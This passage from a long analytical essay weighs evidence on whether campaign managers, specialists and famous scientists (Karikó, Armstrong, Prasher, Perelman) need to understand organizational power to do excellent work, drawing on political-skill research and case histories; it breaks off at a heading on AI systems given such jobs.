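One explanation is that campaign managers need only a rough model of power. These researchers measured errors about what voters think and how they will vote. Overconfident staff may still know the election rules, the main donors, the party leaders who can help them, and the owner of the local newspaper. None of the studies tested this knowledge, and a manager who had none of it would probably do much worse than one who overestimated the vote by five points.

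Another explanation is that the manager often has very little effect on the result. A Democratic presidential campaign could make many mistakes in New York and still win the state easily. NDI argues that what happens inside the campaign often decides who wins, but NDI trains campaigns and so has a reason to believe this. Both views may be right, since good management could matter a great deal in a close district and hardly at all in a safe one.

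Candidates also only have to do better than their opponents to win an election. If two opposing managers both choose their messages badly, one of their candidates will still win, whereas an experiment can fail no matter how badly other laboratories are doing. A win by an inaccurate manager is therefore poor evidence that accuracy has no value. The opposing manager may have been just as inaccurate, and a manager with a much better model might have beaten either of them.

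The research on campaigns described here provides little support for the modest claim that people do the job better when they model power more accurately, because it doesn't include an experiment that tests how much accuracy helps. A political party could run one by paying for polls in a random half of its local campaigns and comparing their results with those of the other half. The strict claim, that the job is impossible without modeling power, is more plausible here than for executives or investigators, but only if the model required is very basic. Someone has to know how candidates win, who the opponents are and where the votes and money might come from, but that person can run a winning campaign despite being overconfident and judging messages poorly.

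## Specialists in organizations, and when political skill affects performance

Chief executives, principal investigators and campaign managers have to find support for a whole organization. Engineers, analysts and salespeople are usually responsible for only one part of the work, and someone else finds the money for it. If some people can do excellent work without modeling power, we should expect to find them among specialists like these.

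Psychologists have studied this question by measuring workers' political skill, the ability to understand other people at work and use that understanding to influence them. Political skill correlates with better performance much more strongly in some jobs than in others.

### How psychologists measure political skill

The standard measure is the Political Skill Inventory, which Gerald Ferris and colleagues published in 2005. Workers rate how strongly they agree with 18 statements about themselves. Blickle, Frieder and Ferris (2018), in *Political Skill*, divide the ability into four parts. The table gives a paraphrased example of each part from Blickle, John and colleagues (2011), *Fit of Political Skill to the Work Context*.

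| Part | What a high scorer claims |
|---|---|
| Social astuteness | To be good at sensing other people's motives and hidden agendas |
| Interpersonal influence | To make most people feel comfortable |
| Networking ability | To put a lot of time and effort into making contacts at work |
| Apparent sincerity | To try to show a genuine interest in others |

Political skill overlaps with modeling power but is a different ability. Only one part of it, social astuteness, is mainly about understanding. The other parts concern how people behave and come across, and none of these examples mentions budgets or who makes which decision. So, as with O*NET's skill ratings, someone could score high with little idea of who controls what. A blunt accountant could score low despite knowing exactly whose approval each department needs.

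The inventory also relies on workers' opinions of themselves. According to *A multi-source, multi-study investigation of job performance prediction by political skill* (Blickle, Ferris and colleagues, 2011), earlier research that used political skill to predict performance relied entirely on such self-reports. Blickle and colleagues added other people's ratings and still found a link with performance. But those raters can be wrong too, and none of these ratings tests accuracy the way Krackhardt's network maps did.

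### Which jobs reward it

In 2015, Munyon and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many earlier studies. Blickle and colleagues report that it found a correlation of .26 between political skill and task performance, meaning how well people carry out their main duties. The correlation with contextual performance, which includes cooperating with and helping coworkers, was .38.

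If political skill and performance were uncorrelated, 50 percent of people with above-average political skill would also perform above average. If both follow a bell curve, that share rises to about 58 percent with a correlation of .26 and about 62 percent with a correlation of .38. Political skill still predicted task performance after Munyon and colleagues controlled for personality and general mental ability, so the link doesn't arise just because clever or outgoing people have more political skill.

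Munyon and colleagues estimated that the true correlation between political skill and task performance lies between −.07 and .52 in about 95 percent of settings. At the bottom of that range, political skill makes no useful difference, while at the top, about two thirds of politically skilled people would be above-average performers.

An earlier meta-analysis by Bing and colleagues (2011) helps explain the variation. They found that political skill is more closely linked to performance in occupations that require more social interaction. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Research on Political Skill*, Minor, a member of the team, compares this with intelligence, which predicts performance much better among engineers than among physical laborers.

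Another possible explanation is that in jobs that consist largely of dealing with people, supervisors rate politically skilled workers higher because they make a better impression, even if their work is no better. Good work in these jobs is often hard to measure, so supervisors have to rely on impressions. Sorting earlier studies by occupation cannot separate these explanations.

The type of social interaction also seems to matter. Blickle, Kramer and colleagues (2009), in *Job demands as a moderator of the political skill‐job performance relationship*, used the psychologist John Holland's classification of work, in which "enterprising" demands include leading, selling, persuading and bargaining, and "social" demands include helping and teaching. Political skill predicted performance better when enterprising demands were high, but social demands made no significant difference to how well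 it predicted performance. Workers rated their own performance, which is a serious weakness. If the result is right, though, a nurse who spends all day with patients may gain less from political skill than a purchasing manager who has to talk suppliers into lower prices.

### A result that seems to clear the specialist

Blickle, John and colleagues tested the same idea with supervisors' ratings. They surveyed employees in a wide range of jobs in a large German city, and 168 supervisors returned ratings. Employees with more political skill got better ratings in jobs that involved a lot of leading, selling and persuading, but political skill had almost no connection with ratings in jobs that involved little of this.

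The supervisors rated how well each person led groups, sold things, bargained and spoke on behalf of others, not how well the specialists did their technical work. The analysis also adjusted for overall job performance. The result is therefore not good evidence that specialists can do without political skill. For a laboratory technician, it means that political skill did not go with a higher rating for tasks that a technician rarely does, and it gives almost no information about whether the technician ran the tests well. Across all 168 employees, political skill had a small correlation of .15 with overall performance.

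*Political Skill and Manager Performance* (2017), by Gansen-Ammann, Meurs and colleagues, looks only at managers and uses ratings from their subordinates. In jobs that involved relatively little persuading and negotiating, managers with average political skill did better than those with less, but above-average skill added little. In jobs that involved a lot of persuading and negotiating, the gains grew larger as political skill increased. The subordinates were again rating leadership and persuasion, so the study doesn't show how much political skill improves the rest of a manager's work.

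### Better work or better ratings

A supervisor's rating is a poor test of political skill because politically skilled people are good at influencing supervisors. Blickle, Frieder and Ferris describe a study by Treadway and colleagues in which supervisors were less likely to see flattery as manipulation when it came from a politically skilled employee. The less flattery supervisors noticed, the more cooperative they judged the employee to be. Other researchers found that reputation accounts for part of the link between political skill and performance ratings.

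Specialists can lose out in the same way. In three of four studies by Witt and Ferris, the employees with the worst performance ratings were highly conscientious but socially unskilled. Such people may work badly with others, which hurts their output. But a supervisor might also give an engineer a low rating for being rigid and demanding when the engineer is right to insist on another test.

In sales jobs, researchers can compare supervisors' ratings with actual sales. Blickle, John and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vinchur and colleagues in which salespeople with more verbal ability got better ratings from their supervisors but sold less. The supervisors may have assumed that people who talked well also sold well.

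Similar evidence exists for self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behavior to suit the people one is with. Moser, Ebner and colleagues combined 35 samples in *Self‐monitoring and job performance* and found an overall correlation with performance of just .12. The correlation appeared in supervisors' ratings but not in measures of what people had achieved. However, self-monitoring is only related to political skill, not identical to it, and the results varied a good deal between samples.

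The best evidence that political skill does more than impress supervisors comes from the second study by Blickle, John and colleagues. It examined self-employed salespeople who worked for a German insurance company and had districts with about the same number of potential clients. The salespeople completed the inventory at the beginning of 2009, and the researchers later obtained the company's records for 144 of them.

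Political skill had a correlation of .14 with the value of each person's sales in 2010. With a correlation of that size, about 54 percent of the more politically skilled salespeople would have above-average sales, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation. The link was a little stronger after the researchers controlled for age, sex, education, experience and time with the company. Political skill also predicted the salespeople's long-term status in the company, but that status depended partly on sales from before 2009. Some salespeople may have rated their political skill highly because they were already successful.

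So political skill probably helps a little in selling insurance. But persuading customers is the main task in that job, and a salesperson can do it without knowing who runs the insurance company. The study is good evidence that skill at influencing people helps when that is the main task, but much weaker evidence that it helps engineers or analysts.

### Specialists in political workplaces

Even a technical job may require political skill if colleagues fight over every decision. In *The Contingent Nature of the Political Skill-Employee Performance Relationship*, Frieder, Ellen and Kapoutsis (2024) surveyed working adults and their supervisors, measuring political skill together with political will, which is roughly a person's willingness to engage in politics. The combination was associated with better task performance and more helpful behavior in more political workplaces, but not in less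 political ones.

This fits the distinction between knowing how power works and using that knowledge. An employee who could win an argument over resources but isn't motivated to take part will get little benefit from the ability. In a calm workplace, such arguments may not arise.

But an earlier study found nearly the opposite. As Blickle, John and colleagues describe it, Kapoutsis and a different team, working in the United States and Greece, found that political skill improved performance in less political workplaces and made almost no difference in more political ones. The results may differ because the earlier study did not take political will into account, or because these effects are small and researchers sometimes find them by chance. Until somebody repeats the comparison with objective measures of work, we can't say with much confidence where political skill helps performance more.

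The case is clearer for promotion. *Getting ahead in murky waters* (2025), a three-wave survey, found that politically skilled employees had closer relationships with their leaders, who in turn considered them more suitable for promotion. The effect was stronger where there was more organizational politics. A specialist who ignores politics in such a workplace may do the job well and still see someone else promoted.

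### Star engineers at Bell Labs

Robert Kelley and Janet Caplan looked more directly at technical work, studying what exceptional engineers did differently at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. Kelley (1999) recalls in *How to be a star engineer* that Bell Labs hired outstanding graduates from the most prestigious universities, but most of them became solid performers of average productivity. In *How Bell Labs creates star performers*, Kelley and Caplan (1993) reported that intelligence did not separate stars from average engineers, since everyone there scored near the top on IQ tests.

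Groups of engineers instead agreed on nine work strategies that made the difference:

- taking initiative
- networking
- self-management
- teamwork
- leadership
- followership, which means helping a leader without needing the credit
- perspective, or seeing one's work in a wider context
- show-and-tell, or presenting ideas well
- organizational savvy, or handling office politics intelligently

Organizational savvy comes last in the 1993 article. Kelley later wrote a book about the strategies, and Smart Business' *Turning your average employees into stars* describes the book as listing them in order of importance, with initiative first and networking second. A 1998 Spokesman-Review report on Kelley's work put organizational savvy eighth, ahead only of show-and-tell. If the newspaper kept Kelley's order, office politics was one of the least important things a star engineer had to master.

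That is some of the best evidence that people can do excellent technical work with only a modest understanding of power. However, the strategies come from what engineers agreed on in discussion, and they may prefer to believe that initiative matters more than politics. The low ranking of organizational savvy may also have the same cause as the result for intelligence. If nearly everyone at Bell Labs understood office politics well enough to get by, that understanding would not distinguish stars from other engineers, even if an engineer without it would have failed.

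Networking is harder to interpret. Smart Business describes it as networking "with those in the know", which suggests that star engineers found people who could answer their questions. An engineer who does this well has an accurate picture of who knows what, and probably of who asks whom for advice. In Krackhardt's study, people who knew who asked whom for advice tended to have a reputation for power. Star engineers may therefore have learned about influence in the laboratory while seeking only technical help, without thinking of it as politics.

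### When the best specialist becomes the manager

The Peter Principle holds that organizations keep promoting people who are good at their current jobs until they reach a job they can't do. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) tested this claim in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*. Their test helps show whether doing specialist work well takes the same abilities as running a group. If it does, the best specialists should make the best managers.

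Fin24's *Why the wrong people often get promoted* (2019) describes a study of sales records from 131 firms, covering 38,843 workers, of whom 1,553 became managers. Firms tended to promote their best salespeople, but among those promoted, the best salespeople became worse managers than the others. Other information in the firms' records predicted good management better than sales did, so the firms could have chosen differently.

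This can happen even if being good at selling doesn't make someone worse at managing. Suppose a firm scores its staff from 0 to 10 on both sales and managerial promise, and promotes anyone whose total is at least 12. A salesperson with 10 for sales needs only 2 for promise, while one with 5 for sales needs 7. If every level of promise is equally common at every level of sales, the promoted salespeople with 10 for sales will average 6 for promise, and those with 5 will average 8.5. Among those promoted, the best salespeople will be worse managers on average, even though sales and promise are unrelated across the staff.

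The result still shows that excellent salespeople can lack something that managing requires. Political skill seems to help in sales, so the best salespeople are probably better than most people at influencing others. This makes it doubtful that they lack political skill. They may instead lack patience with weaker colleagues, or skill at planning other people's work.

Firms may also have a reason to accept some bad managers. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* explains that the chance of promotion may keep salespeople working hard. In that case, a firm that promoted people purely for managerial ability might get better managers but lose sales.

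### Managing a team with little politics

In *How do you identify a good manager?*, Ben Weidmann, Joseph Vecci and colleagues (2026) studied management in an experiment with almost no politics. They assigned managers to teams at random and measured how much each manager changed the team's results.

They defined a good manager as someone who consistently gets a team to produce more than the sum of its parts. Suppose three workers' individual abilities predict a team score of 50, but the team scores 56 under a particular manager. The manager may have helped, or the three may have got on well. If the same manager then leads several other randomly chosen teams, and those teams beat their predicted scores by an average of 5 points, luck becomes a less likely explanation. Random assignment also stops managers from picking the strongest workers or the easiest teams.

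In a 2024 version of *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, Weidmann and colleagues estimated that a good manager had about twice as much effect on a team as a good worker. Managers did better if they had higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and more skill at economic decisions, which roughly means making good use of limited resources. Age, gender and ethnicity did not predict success.

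People who volunteered to be in charge did worse than people chosen by lottery, partly because the volunteers overestimated their social skills. This is a reason to be cautious about the Political Skill Inventory, since a worker who wrongly believes they understand people will get a high score. It also shows that people can want to be in charge without being good at it.

The managers in this experiment had no board to satisfy and no career in the organization to protect. The experimenters assigned them to teams at random and did not keep them with one team long enough to form lasting alliances. Under these conditions, a person can manage well mainly by deciding who should do what. But the experimenters had already handled much of what makes an executive's job open-ended.

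The results seem to carry over to some real jobs. In the 2025 version, Weidmann and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to show that people who succeeded in the laboratory were substantially more likely to be promoted at work. They also measured the skills of store managers at a large retail company and found that those skills predicted sales. A one-standard-deviation increase in manager quality, roughly the difference between an average manager and one better than five out of six managers, was associated with $4.1 million (25 percent) more in annual sales per store.

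This is better evidence about performance than most research on political skill offers, because customers' purchases don't depend on what the boss thinks of the manager. But a store manager at a large chain has a much narrower job than a chief executive. Head office typically decides what the stores sell and how much money they get, so the manager can concentrate on running the store.

### Buffering and technical career ladders

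Organizations often arrange work so that specialists deal even less with these matters. The sociologist James Thompson called this "buffering" in *Organizations in Action* (1967). He argued that organizations work most efficiently when they protect their technical core, the people and equipment that do the main work, from outside uncertainty.

Thompson described several ways of doing this, which Nickols (2019) lists in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*. An organization can surround the core with departments that handle what comes in and what goes out. In a factory, buyers keep a stock of parts so that a late delivery doesn't stop production, and a warehouse holds finished goods until they are sold. The organization can also smooth out demand, for example by offering discounts in quiet months. It tries to predict the changes it can't prevent and prepare for them. If all this fails, it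 rations its services, as a busy hospital does when it treats the most urgent cases first.

An engineer in such an organization doesn't have to know why a supplier is late or which customer is threatening to leave, but someone else does, usually a manager. Gansen-Ammann and colleagues describe Thompson's managers as the link between the technical work and the people who set the organization's strategy. Latour's laboratory head filled the same role for the collaborator who wanted only to do science.

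Buffering, as Thompson described it, mainly protects against uncertainty from outside the organization, so it gives specialists less protection from their own colleagues. A stock of parts won't help an engineer whose department is about to lose its best people to another project. That engineer needs a manager who can argue for the department in the meeting where staffing is decided.

Protection also has drawbacks. Engineers who never hear from customers, for example, can spend a year perfecting something nobody wants. In a review of research on buffering, Lynn (2005) notes that organizations tend to be more innovative and responsive when they are exposed to the market, but must limit outside influence to work efficiently.

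A technical career ladder protects specialists in a different way. It offers people who continue to do technical work a series of senior ranks, with pay and status comparable to those of managers. Without these ranks, an excellent engineer may have to become a manager to get a raise, and the company may lose a good engineer to a management job they do badly. The ladder lets the company reward engineers without changing their jobs, which would partly address the problem that Benson and colleagues found, where companies had to use promotion both to reward past work and to choose managers.

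Moving up the career ladder still involves politics, because somebody has to decide who is promoted. An engineer may need a senior colleague to argue for the promotion, and at the highest ranks may have to persuade several teams to adopt the same design. Specialists can ignore power most easily if they are content with their rank and have a manager who values their work.

### Whether the specialist's job is still open-ended

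Buffering narrows a job but doesn't necessarily make it easier. An engineer whose company asks her to find out why a new telephone switch keeps failing may need a year to do it, and nobody can tell her which steps to take. But the company has already chosen the problem, paid for the equipment and found customers for the switch. She succeeds if she finds the fault, whatever the other departments think of it.

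Suppose the same engineer has to persuade the company that the switch is worth saving. She has to compete with another project for money, and she needs testers who work for someone else. The technical problem is the same, but only this second job is fully open-ended, because its resources are not given in advance and her success depends on other people's choices.

Many specialists' jobs fall somewhere between the two. The Bell Labs engineers thought that stars took initiative, built networks and led others, all of which go beyond an assigned task. An engineer who does only the protected part of the job may do it superbly, but the Bell Labs engineers would probably not consider her a star.

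A specialist who does only that part while oblivious to power does not refute the strict claim, but she does show that an organization can separate much difficult and valuable work from the task of gaining support for it. How complete that separation can be is harder to judge, because a good manager's protection is easy to overlook while it works. Researchers could learn more by comparing specialists' work before and after their protective managers leave. If the work suffers when nobody replaces the manager, some of what looked like the specialist's own performance depended on the manager's knowledge of who controlled what.

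## Four scientists and inventors often called naive about power

Katalin Karikó won a Nobel Prize for messenger RNA research that helped make Covid-19 vaccines possible, long after the University of Pennsylvania had demoted her. Edwin Armstrong developed FM radio and spent his last years suing companies that used it. Douglas Prasher, who first cloned the gene for a glowing jellyfish protein, was driving a van for a car dealership when three other scientists won a Nobel Prize for work on that protein. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old math problem, then refused his field's most prestigious prize and left the profession.

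To judge whether these four show that great work doesn't require modeling power, we need to find out what each of them understood. A person who seems naive may not know how power works, may know but not use that knowledge, or may not care about having power. We also need to separate producing a result from getting it funded, adopted and credited. Unlike a proof, which is correct whether or not anyone reads it, a radio system is useless until stations broadcast with it and listeners buy new sets.

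### Katalin Karikó

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions that cells use to make proteins. Karikó hoped to use it to make cells produce their own cures. According to the Academy of Achievement, the University of Pennsylvania hired her in 1989 to work on mRNA with the cardiologist Elliot Barnathan. Interest in the technology soon faded, funders repeatedly rejected her applications, and the university demoted her in 1995.

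Yale Scientific's *From “Not Good Enough” to Nobel Prize Winner* (2024) describes Karikó's demotion as an ultimatum to either leave the university or accept a lower position that would set her career back by years. She stayed and kept working on mRNA. By then, if not earlier, she knew that her position depended on winning grants and that mRNA was not winning them. A scientist who cared most about her rank would have looked for a topic that funders liked. Karikó seems to have understood how the university worked and continued despite knowing the harm to her career.

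She also had protectors. Barnathan supported her until he left Penn in 1997, and then another colleague, David Langer, hired her. The Academy of Achievement calls their support crucial. This buffering depended on two people who could have changed jobs at any time.

Karikó did some of the persuading that her research needed, and she found her most important ally herself. Deseret News (2023) reports that many colleagues at Penn disparaged her research and some refused to work with her, but she persuaded Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to develop an HIV vaccine, to join her in trying to modify mRNA. Like the diabetes researchers who wanted somatostatin, Weissman had a use for what she was offering. She may have recognized this and appealed to it, or he may have been the first person to listen.

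Money remained a problem even with Weissman's help. He said that funders and journals gave him and Karikó little encouragement, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* (2023). Penn later told Karikó that she was "not of faculty quality" and removed her from her laboratory space, according to *The University of Pennsylvania Demoted Katalin Karikó* (2023), a blog post that dates her demotion to the late 1990s. In 2013 she left for BioNTech, a German company that later developed a Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer. She told the Nobel organization that she had been "kicked out" of Penn (Fortune, 2023).

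Two former Penn physicians told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) that her account of repeated rejection was accurate. When the newspaper asked whether Penn should have given her tenure, the university praised her contributions and did not answer the question.

Karikó lost rank, pay and lab space, which may have slowed her research. It is less clear that political naivety caused these losses. Reviewers doubted mRNA itself, so a more diplomatic applicant with the same idea might also have been rejected. She could probably have avoided the rejections by giving up the idea, but then she would not have produced the result.

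### Edwin Armstrong

Lessing's 1956 biography of Armstrong, *Man of High Fidelity*, describes him as "worldly yet never losing a certain original naivety". His finances show the worldly side. *Radio Revolutionary*, in Invention & Technology, reports that Westinghouse paid him $335,000 in 1920 for the rights to two of his earlier radio circuits. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) then gave him $200,000 and 60,000 shares for a third. Another 20,000 shares for consulting made him RCA's largest stockholder, and he sold most of his stock just before the crash of 1929.

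Armstrong could therefore pay for his FM research himself, and he depended on other people's approval less than most inventors have. Columbia University gave him a professorship, a basement laboratory and electricity, and he bought the equipment and paid his assistants.

AM radio carries sound by varying the height of the radio wave, which static also disturbs. FM varies the spacing of the wave crests instead, so static affects it much less. But FM needed new transmitters, new receivers and a wide band of frequencies. Armstrong could get it working by himself, but to make it useful he needed broadcasters, manufacturers and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controlled the frequencies.

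In December 1933, Armstrong demonstrated his FM radio system to RCA's president, David Sarnoff, a friend of twenty years. RCA let him test it from the Empire State Building. Armstrong later testified that when Sarnoff asked why he was pushing so hard, he replied that the radio industry needed something to revive it during the Depression. Sarnoff said, "This is a revolution." Armstrong thought this was all the more reason to hurry.

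If Armstrong remembered the conversation correctly, he had thought about what the industry needed but not enough about what RCA could lose. RCA owned the largest AM network, and FM would make room for many new stations. In April 1935, RCA asked him to remove his equipment to make way for television experiments. A month later, he still defended Sarnoff against critics at RCA's annual meeting, though he added, "I have a row on with him now."

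He soon revised his opinion. In January 1936 he told the New York Times that "vested interests, habits, customs and legislation" might delay FM but could not prevent it. He was right in the long run, but he also expected FM transmitters to go up that year. The FCC did not give him even an experimental license until the end of 1936, and only after he had threatened to take the invention abroad.

Armstrong did a good deal of maneuvering himself. He decided to keep his patents and license them because, according to Lessing, two years of dealing with the industry had convinced him that it would not use FM if it controlled the patents. He sold RCA shares to buy land for a station and ordered a transmitter from RCA to save time. The station went on the air in July 1939. General Electric began selling FM sets under his license, and by the end of the year the FCC had 150 applications for FM stations.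 In 1940 he refused RCA's offer of $1 million for the patents, with no royalties.

Armstrong's success did not last. After the Second World War, the FCC moved FM to higher frequencies, which made about half a million existing receivers obsolete. RCA began selling FM sets with a circuit it presented as its own. In 1948 Armstrong sued RCA and other companies for infringing his patents, and he said they would stall until he was "dead or broke."

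That was strategic competitive reasoning, and the prediction was accurate. The case dragged on, his legal costs rose and his royalties fell. He took his own life in 1954. His widow, Marion, continued the litigation, and by late 1967 she had won all 21 infringement suits.

Armstrong is a poor example of someone who did not model his rival. He misjudged Sarnoff at first and may have misjudged how much a long lawsuit would cost him, but he understood much of what he was facing and tried to act on it. It isn't clear that he should have accepted the million dollars, since the courts eventually upheld his claims.

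Historians also disagree about how hostile RCA was. Lessing knew Armstrong for fifteen years and admits that his book is partisan. Frost, in *Early FM radio*, argues that the usual story leaves out scores of other people who contributed to FM. According to Radio World, Frost traces the technology to a 1902 patent application and rejects the belief that RCA did everything it could to kill FM. The Linda Hall Library says Sarnoff was reluctant at first because he did not want to divert resources from television. If that is right, Armstrong may have gone from trusting Sarnoff too much to seeing too much hostility in him. In both cases he would have been modeling a rival, but inaccurately.

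### Douglas Prasher

The jellyfish *Aequorea victoria* makes a green fluorescent protein, or GFP. Prasher realized that if researchers attached the GFP gene to a second gene, the glow would show when and where in an organism the second gene was active. Unlike most light-producing proteins, GFP did not seem to need a separate chemical to glow, so it could work as a label inside living cells.

According to Discover magazine, he tried to develop the idea at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, where he started work in 1987. The American Cancer Society gave him $200,000 to clone the gene, and he succeeded. But the National Institutes of Health and other funders refused to pay for an experiment to show that it worked in other organisms, which many experts doubted. Most of his colleagues studied marine biology or ecology, and few cared about his project.

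In 1992 he doubted that he would get tenure, told the committee to stop its review, and gave himself a year to find another job. He then mailed the gene to two scientists who had asked for it, Martin Chalfie at Columbia University and Roger Tsien at the University of California, San Diego. Within a month, Chalfie's group had made bacteria glow. Chalfie did not need a new grant, because the work fitted into his existing project on roundworms. His laboratory did not own the right kind of microscope, so he asked salesmen to bring demonstration models and used them for experiments.

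Prasher told Discover that when he gave the gene away, he knew it could be "incredibly useful" and that Chalfie and Tsien had "resources way beyond mine, by orders of magnitude". He understood who had money, and he put the gene where it was most likely to be useful. Boing Boing's *Scientist who did groundwork for Chemistry Nobel now works for $10/h* (2008) also quotes him as saying that scientists who use public funds have "an obligation to share".

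Prasher paid much less attention to who might help him. Osamu Shimomura, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Chalfie and Tsien, had done basic research on the same protein and also worked at Woods Hole. When Discover asked Prasher whether he had thought of approaching Shimomura, he said, "It never occurred to me." He also didn't tell his former mentor, Milton Cormier, that he was leaving. Cormier says he could have found Prasher a position in the pharmaceutical industry.

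This is the clearest evidence of not knowing, or at least not thinking, in any of the four careers. But Prasher's wife said the reason was that he doesn't like asking for favors, and Discover reports that the lack of funding and mentorship had left him depressed. Someone in that state might recognize a possible ally and still not call. Asking Shimomura might also have achieved little, since he was one of the experts who doubted that the gene would work in other organisms.

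Luck mattered too. Chalfie first called Prasher in 1989, and Prasher promised to get in touch when he had cloned the gene. Prasher says he later left a voice message, but Chalfie does not remember receiving it. Chalfie thinks that if they had done the experiment a few years earlier, Prasher might have stayed at Woods Hole.

Instead, Prasher moved between government and contract research jobs until 2006, when he lost his position after NASA reduced its support for life sciences. He was unemployed for nearly a year before he started driving the van. He now believes he might have stayed in science if he had built more connections. He did receive some credit, as a coauthor of Chalfie's 1994 paper in *Science* and as joint holder of a patent that earned him a few hundred thousand dollars over 15 years. In 2010 he found another research job, and Grant reports in *What Ever Happened to Douglas Prasher?*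 that he later returned to academic science.

### Grigori Perelman

Perelman is the most tempting counterexample because he seems to have needed nobody. *Manifold Destiny* (Nasar and Gruber, 2006) is a New Yorker article that tells his story, based partly on an interview with him. After about three years at American universities, he turned down several job offers and returned in 1995 to the Steklov Institute in St. Petersburg, which paid him less than $100 a month. He told a friend that he had saved enough in the United States to live on for the rest of his life. He had few duties and needed little beyond time and other mathematicians' papers.

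The Poincaré conjecture is, roughly, that any three-dimensional space is a sphere if it is finite, has no edges, and allows every loop in it to shrink to a point. Richard Hamilton had invented the Ricci flow, a way of gradually smoothing such spaces, but could not deal with places where it broke down. Perelman thought he saw a solution and wrote to Hamilton in 1996, hoping to collaborate. Hamilton did not reply, so Perelman worked alone. In November 2002 he posted the first of three papers online and sent a summary to a dozen mathematicians.

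Perelman left the checking of his proof to others. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, supported two teams that spent years filling in the steps he had compressed. When a member of one team wrote to say that the proof was right, Perelman did not answer. He told Nasar and Gruber that he stayed away to avoid influencing the process. Latour's laboratory head gave the same reason for staying in his office while assessors visited. That reason makes sense only if a person knows that he might influence the people judging the work.

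In 2006 two other mathematicians published a paper of more than 300 pages that they described as a complete proof. They wrote that they had replaced some of Perelman's arguments because they could not follow them. Several mathematicians disputed that the paper added anything significant. Perelman said it was not clear what the two had contributed, but that he was not outraged because other people did worse.

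Perelman complained that most mathematicians were "conformists" who were more or less honest themselves but tolerated colleagues who were not. He said that while he was obscure, he could either make a fuss about this or keep quiet and let people treat him "as a pet". The Fields Medal, often compared to a Nobel Prize, would make him too conspicuous to keep quiet, so he had to quit. When Nasar and Gruber asked whether he was giving up any chance of influencing mathematics, he answered angrily, "I am not a politician!"

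Nautilus calls him "completely uninterested in academic politics". He may have had no political ambitions, but he understood the politics of his field well enough to reject it. He had a theory of how mathematicians treated people who broke the rules, and he predicted how fame would change his own choices. But his understanding may not have been accurate. His claim that almost all mathematicians were conformists is sweeping, and many of them had worked hard to confirm his proof and give him the credit.

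Perelman gave up his career and the recognition that went with it, and in 2010 he refused the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize. Whether this was a loss depends on what he wanted, and he said the Fields Medal was "completely irrelevant" to him because a correct proof needed no other recognition.

### Producing a result and getting it adopted

None of the four did badly at the technical work, though Prasher did not complete the last experiment. Their records at the other stages are much more mixed.

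| | Producing the result | Getting funding | Getting others to adopt it | Getting credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karikó | Well, with Weissman | Badly at Penn | Slowly, and mainly through companies | Late, but in full |
| Armstrong | Well | Well, from his own earlier inventions | Well until the FCC moved the FM band | Mostly after his death |
| Prasher | Well as far as the cloned gene | Badly after his first grant | Well, by giving it to richer laboratories | In part |
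| Perelman | Well | He needed very little | Well, but others did most of the work | In full, and he refused much of it |

A lack of funding can also prevent a scientist from producing the result. Prasher had the idea for the experiment that Chalfie later completed in a month, but could not find anyone to pay for it. Perelman did not have this problem because he could do his work on paper. How far specialists can separate technical work from power therefore depends largely on how much they need other people's money, equipment and permission.

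Armstrong paid for his independence by selling inventions to companies. Karikó depended on colleagues willing to keep her in their groups. Even Perelman had savings, and whatever his reasons for saving, the money meant that no employer or funding agency could make him change direction. Resources and freedom are forms of power in Carlsmith's sense, so Perelman may have used some knowledge of power to reach a position where he could ignore it.

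Adoption is different because technical skill and private money cannot guarantee it. Armstrong built an excellent system, but he had to persuade regulators, manufacturers and broadcasters to change at about the same time, and the FCC could make existing receivers obsolete with one decision. Prasher's generosity was enough to start the spread of GFP because scientists only needed a copy of the gene and could see for themselves whether it worked.

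### The careers nobody hears about

Famous cases make naivety look safer than it is. In an example with invented numbers, half of 1,000 equally talented scientists understand power. Of those, 80 percent keep their jobs long enough to finish their best work, compared with 20 percent of the others. One in five of those who finish makes a famous discovery.

| | Understand power | Do not understand power |
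|---|---|---|
| Scientists at the start | 500 | 500 |
| Finish their best work | 400 | 100 |
| Make a famous discovery | 80 | 20 |
| Share of the original group who become famous | 16% | 4% |

In this example, naivety makes a scientist a quarter as likely to become famous. A reader who knows only the 20 famous naive scientists might still conclude that naivety does little harm, because the other 480 left no famous work to write about. Journalists can make the distortion worse, because a neglected genius makes a better story than a well-connected one. If they profile half of the famous naive scientists and a tenth of the famous politically alert ones, they will publish ten stories about naive scientists and eight about alert ones.

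Prasher is known because he mailed the gene to two people who later won the Nobel Prize. If nobody had asked for it, he would probably be an unknown former biochemist whose work stopped when his money ran out. Discover points out that nobody can tell how many other researchers left science for similar reasons, or what they would have discovered.

Karikó's success raises the same difficulty. Times Higher Education's *Karikó's Nobel* (2023) asks whether her prize will lead universities and funders to correct their biases, or is only a heart-warming exception in a reasonably fair system. We cannot answer that from her career alone, because we would also need to know what happened to other scientists whose ideas were rejected, including those who were wrong.

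People also tend to call someone naive after seeing how things turned out. If the courts had ruled for Armstrong in 1949, his refusal to sell the patents would look shrewd, even though he would have known the same things when he refused. Famous cases can also exaggerate how much naive people suffer, because they leave out quiet successes, such as a scientist who ignores politics for thirty years under a protective manager.

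### Testing the strict claim

The selection problem matters much less for the claim that a job strictly requires modeling power, because one genuine exception would refute it, however unusual the person was and however we heard of them.

None of the four did a whole open-ended job without understanding power. Karikó's and Armstrong's work depended heavily on other people's decisions, but both knew a good deal about the opposition they faced. Prasher came closest to lacking that understanding, at least about allies, but he handed over his project before it was finished. Perelman finished his proof alone, but he had firm views about power in mathematics. The proof's acceptance depended on other people's choices but its correctness did not, so his task was not fully open-ended.

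He does refute the broader claim that exceptionally difficult and original work requires continually planning around power. His example may be hard to generalize, because few other kinds of research cost as little as mathematics or produce results that strangers can check without the author's help.

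## AI systems given managers' and researchers' jobs

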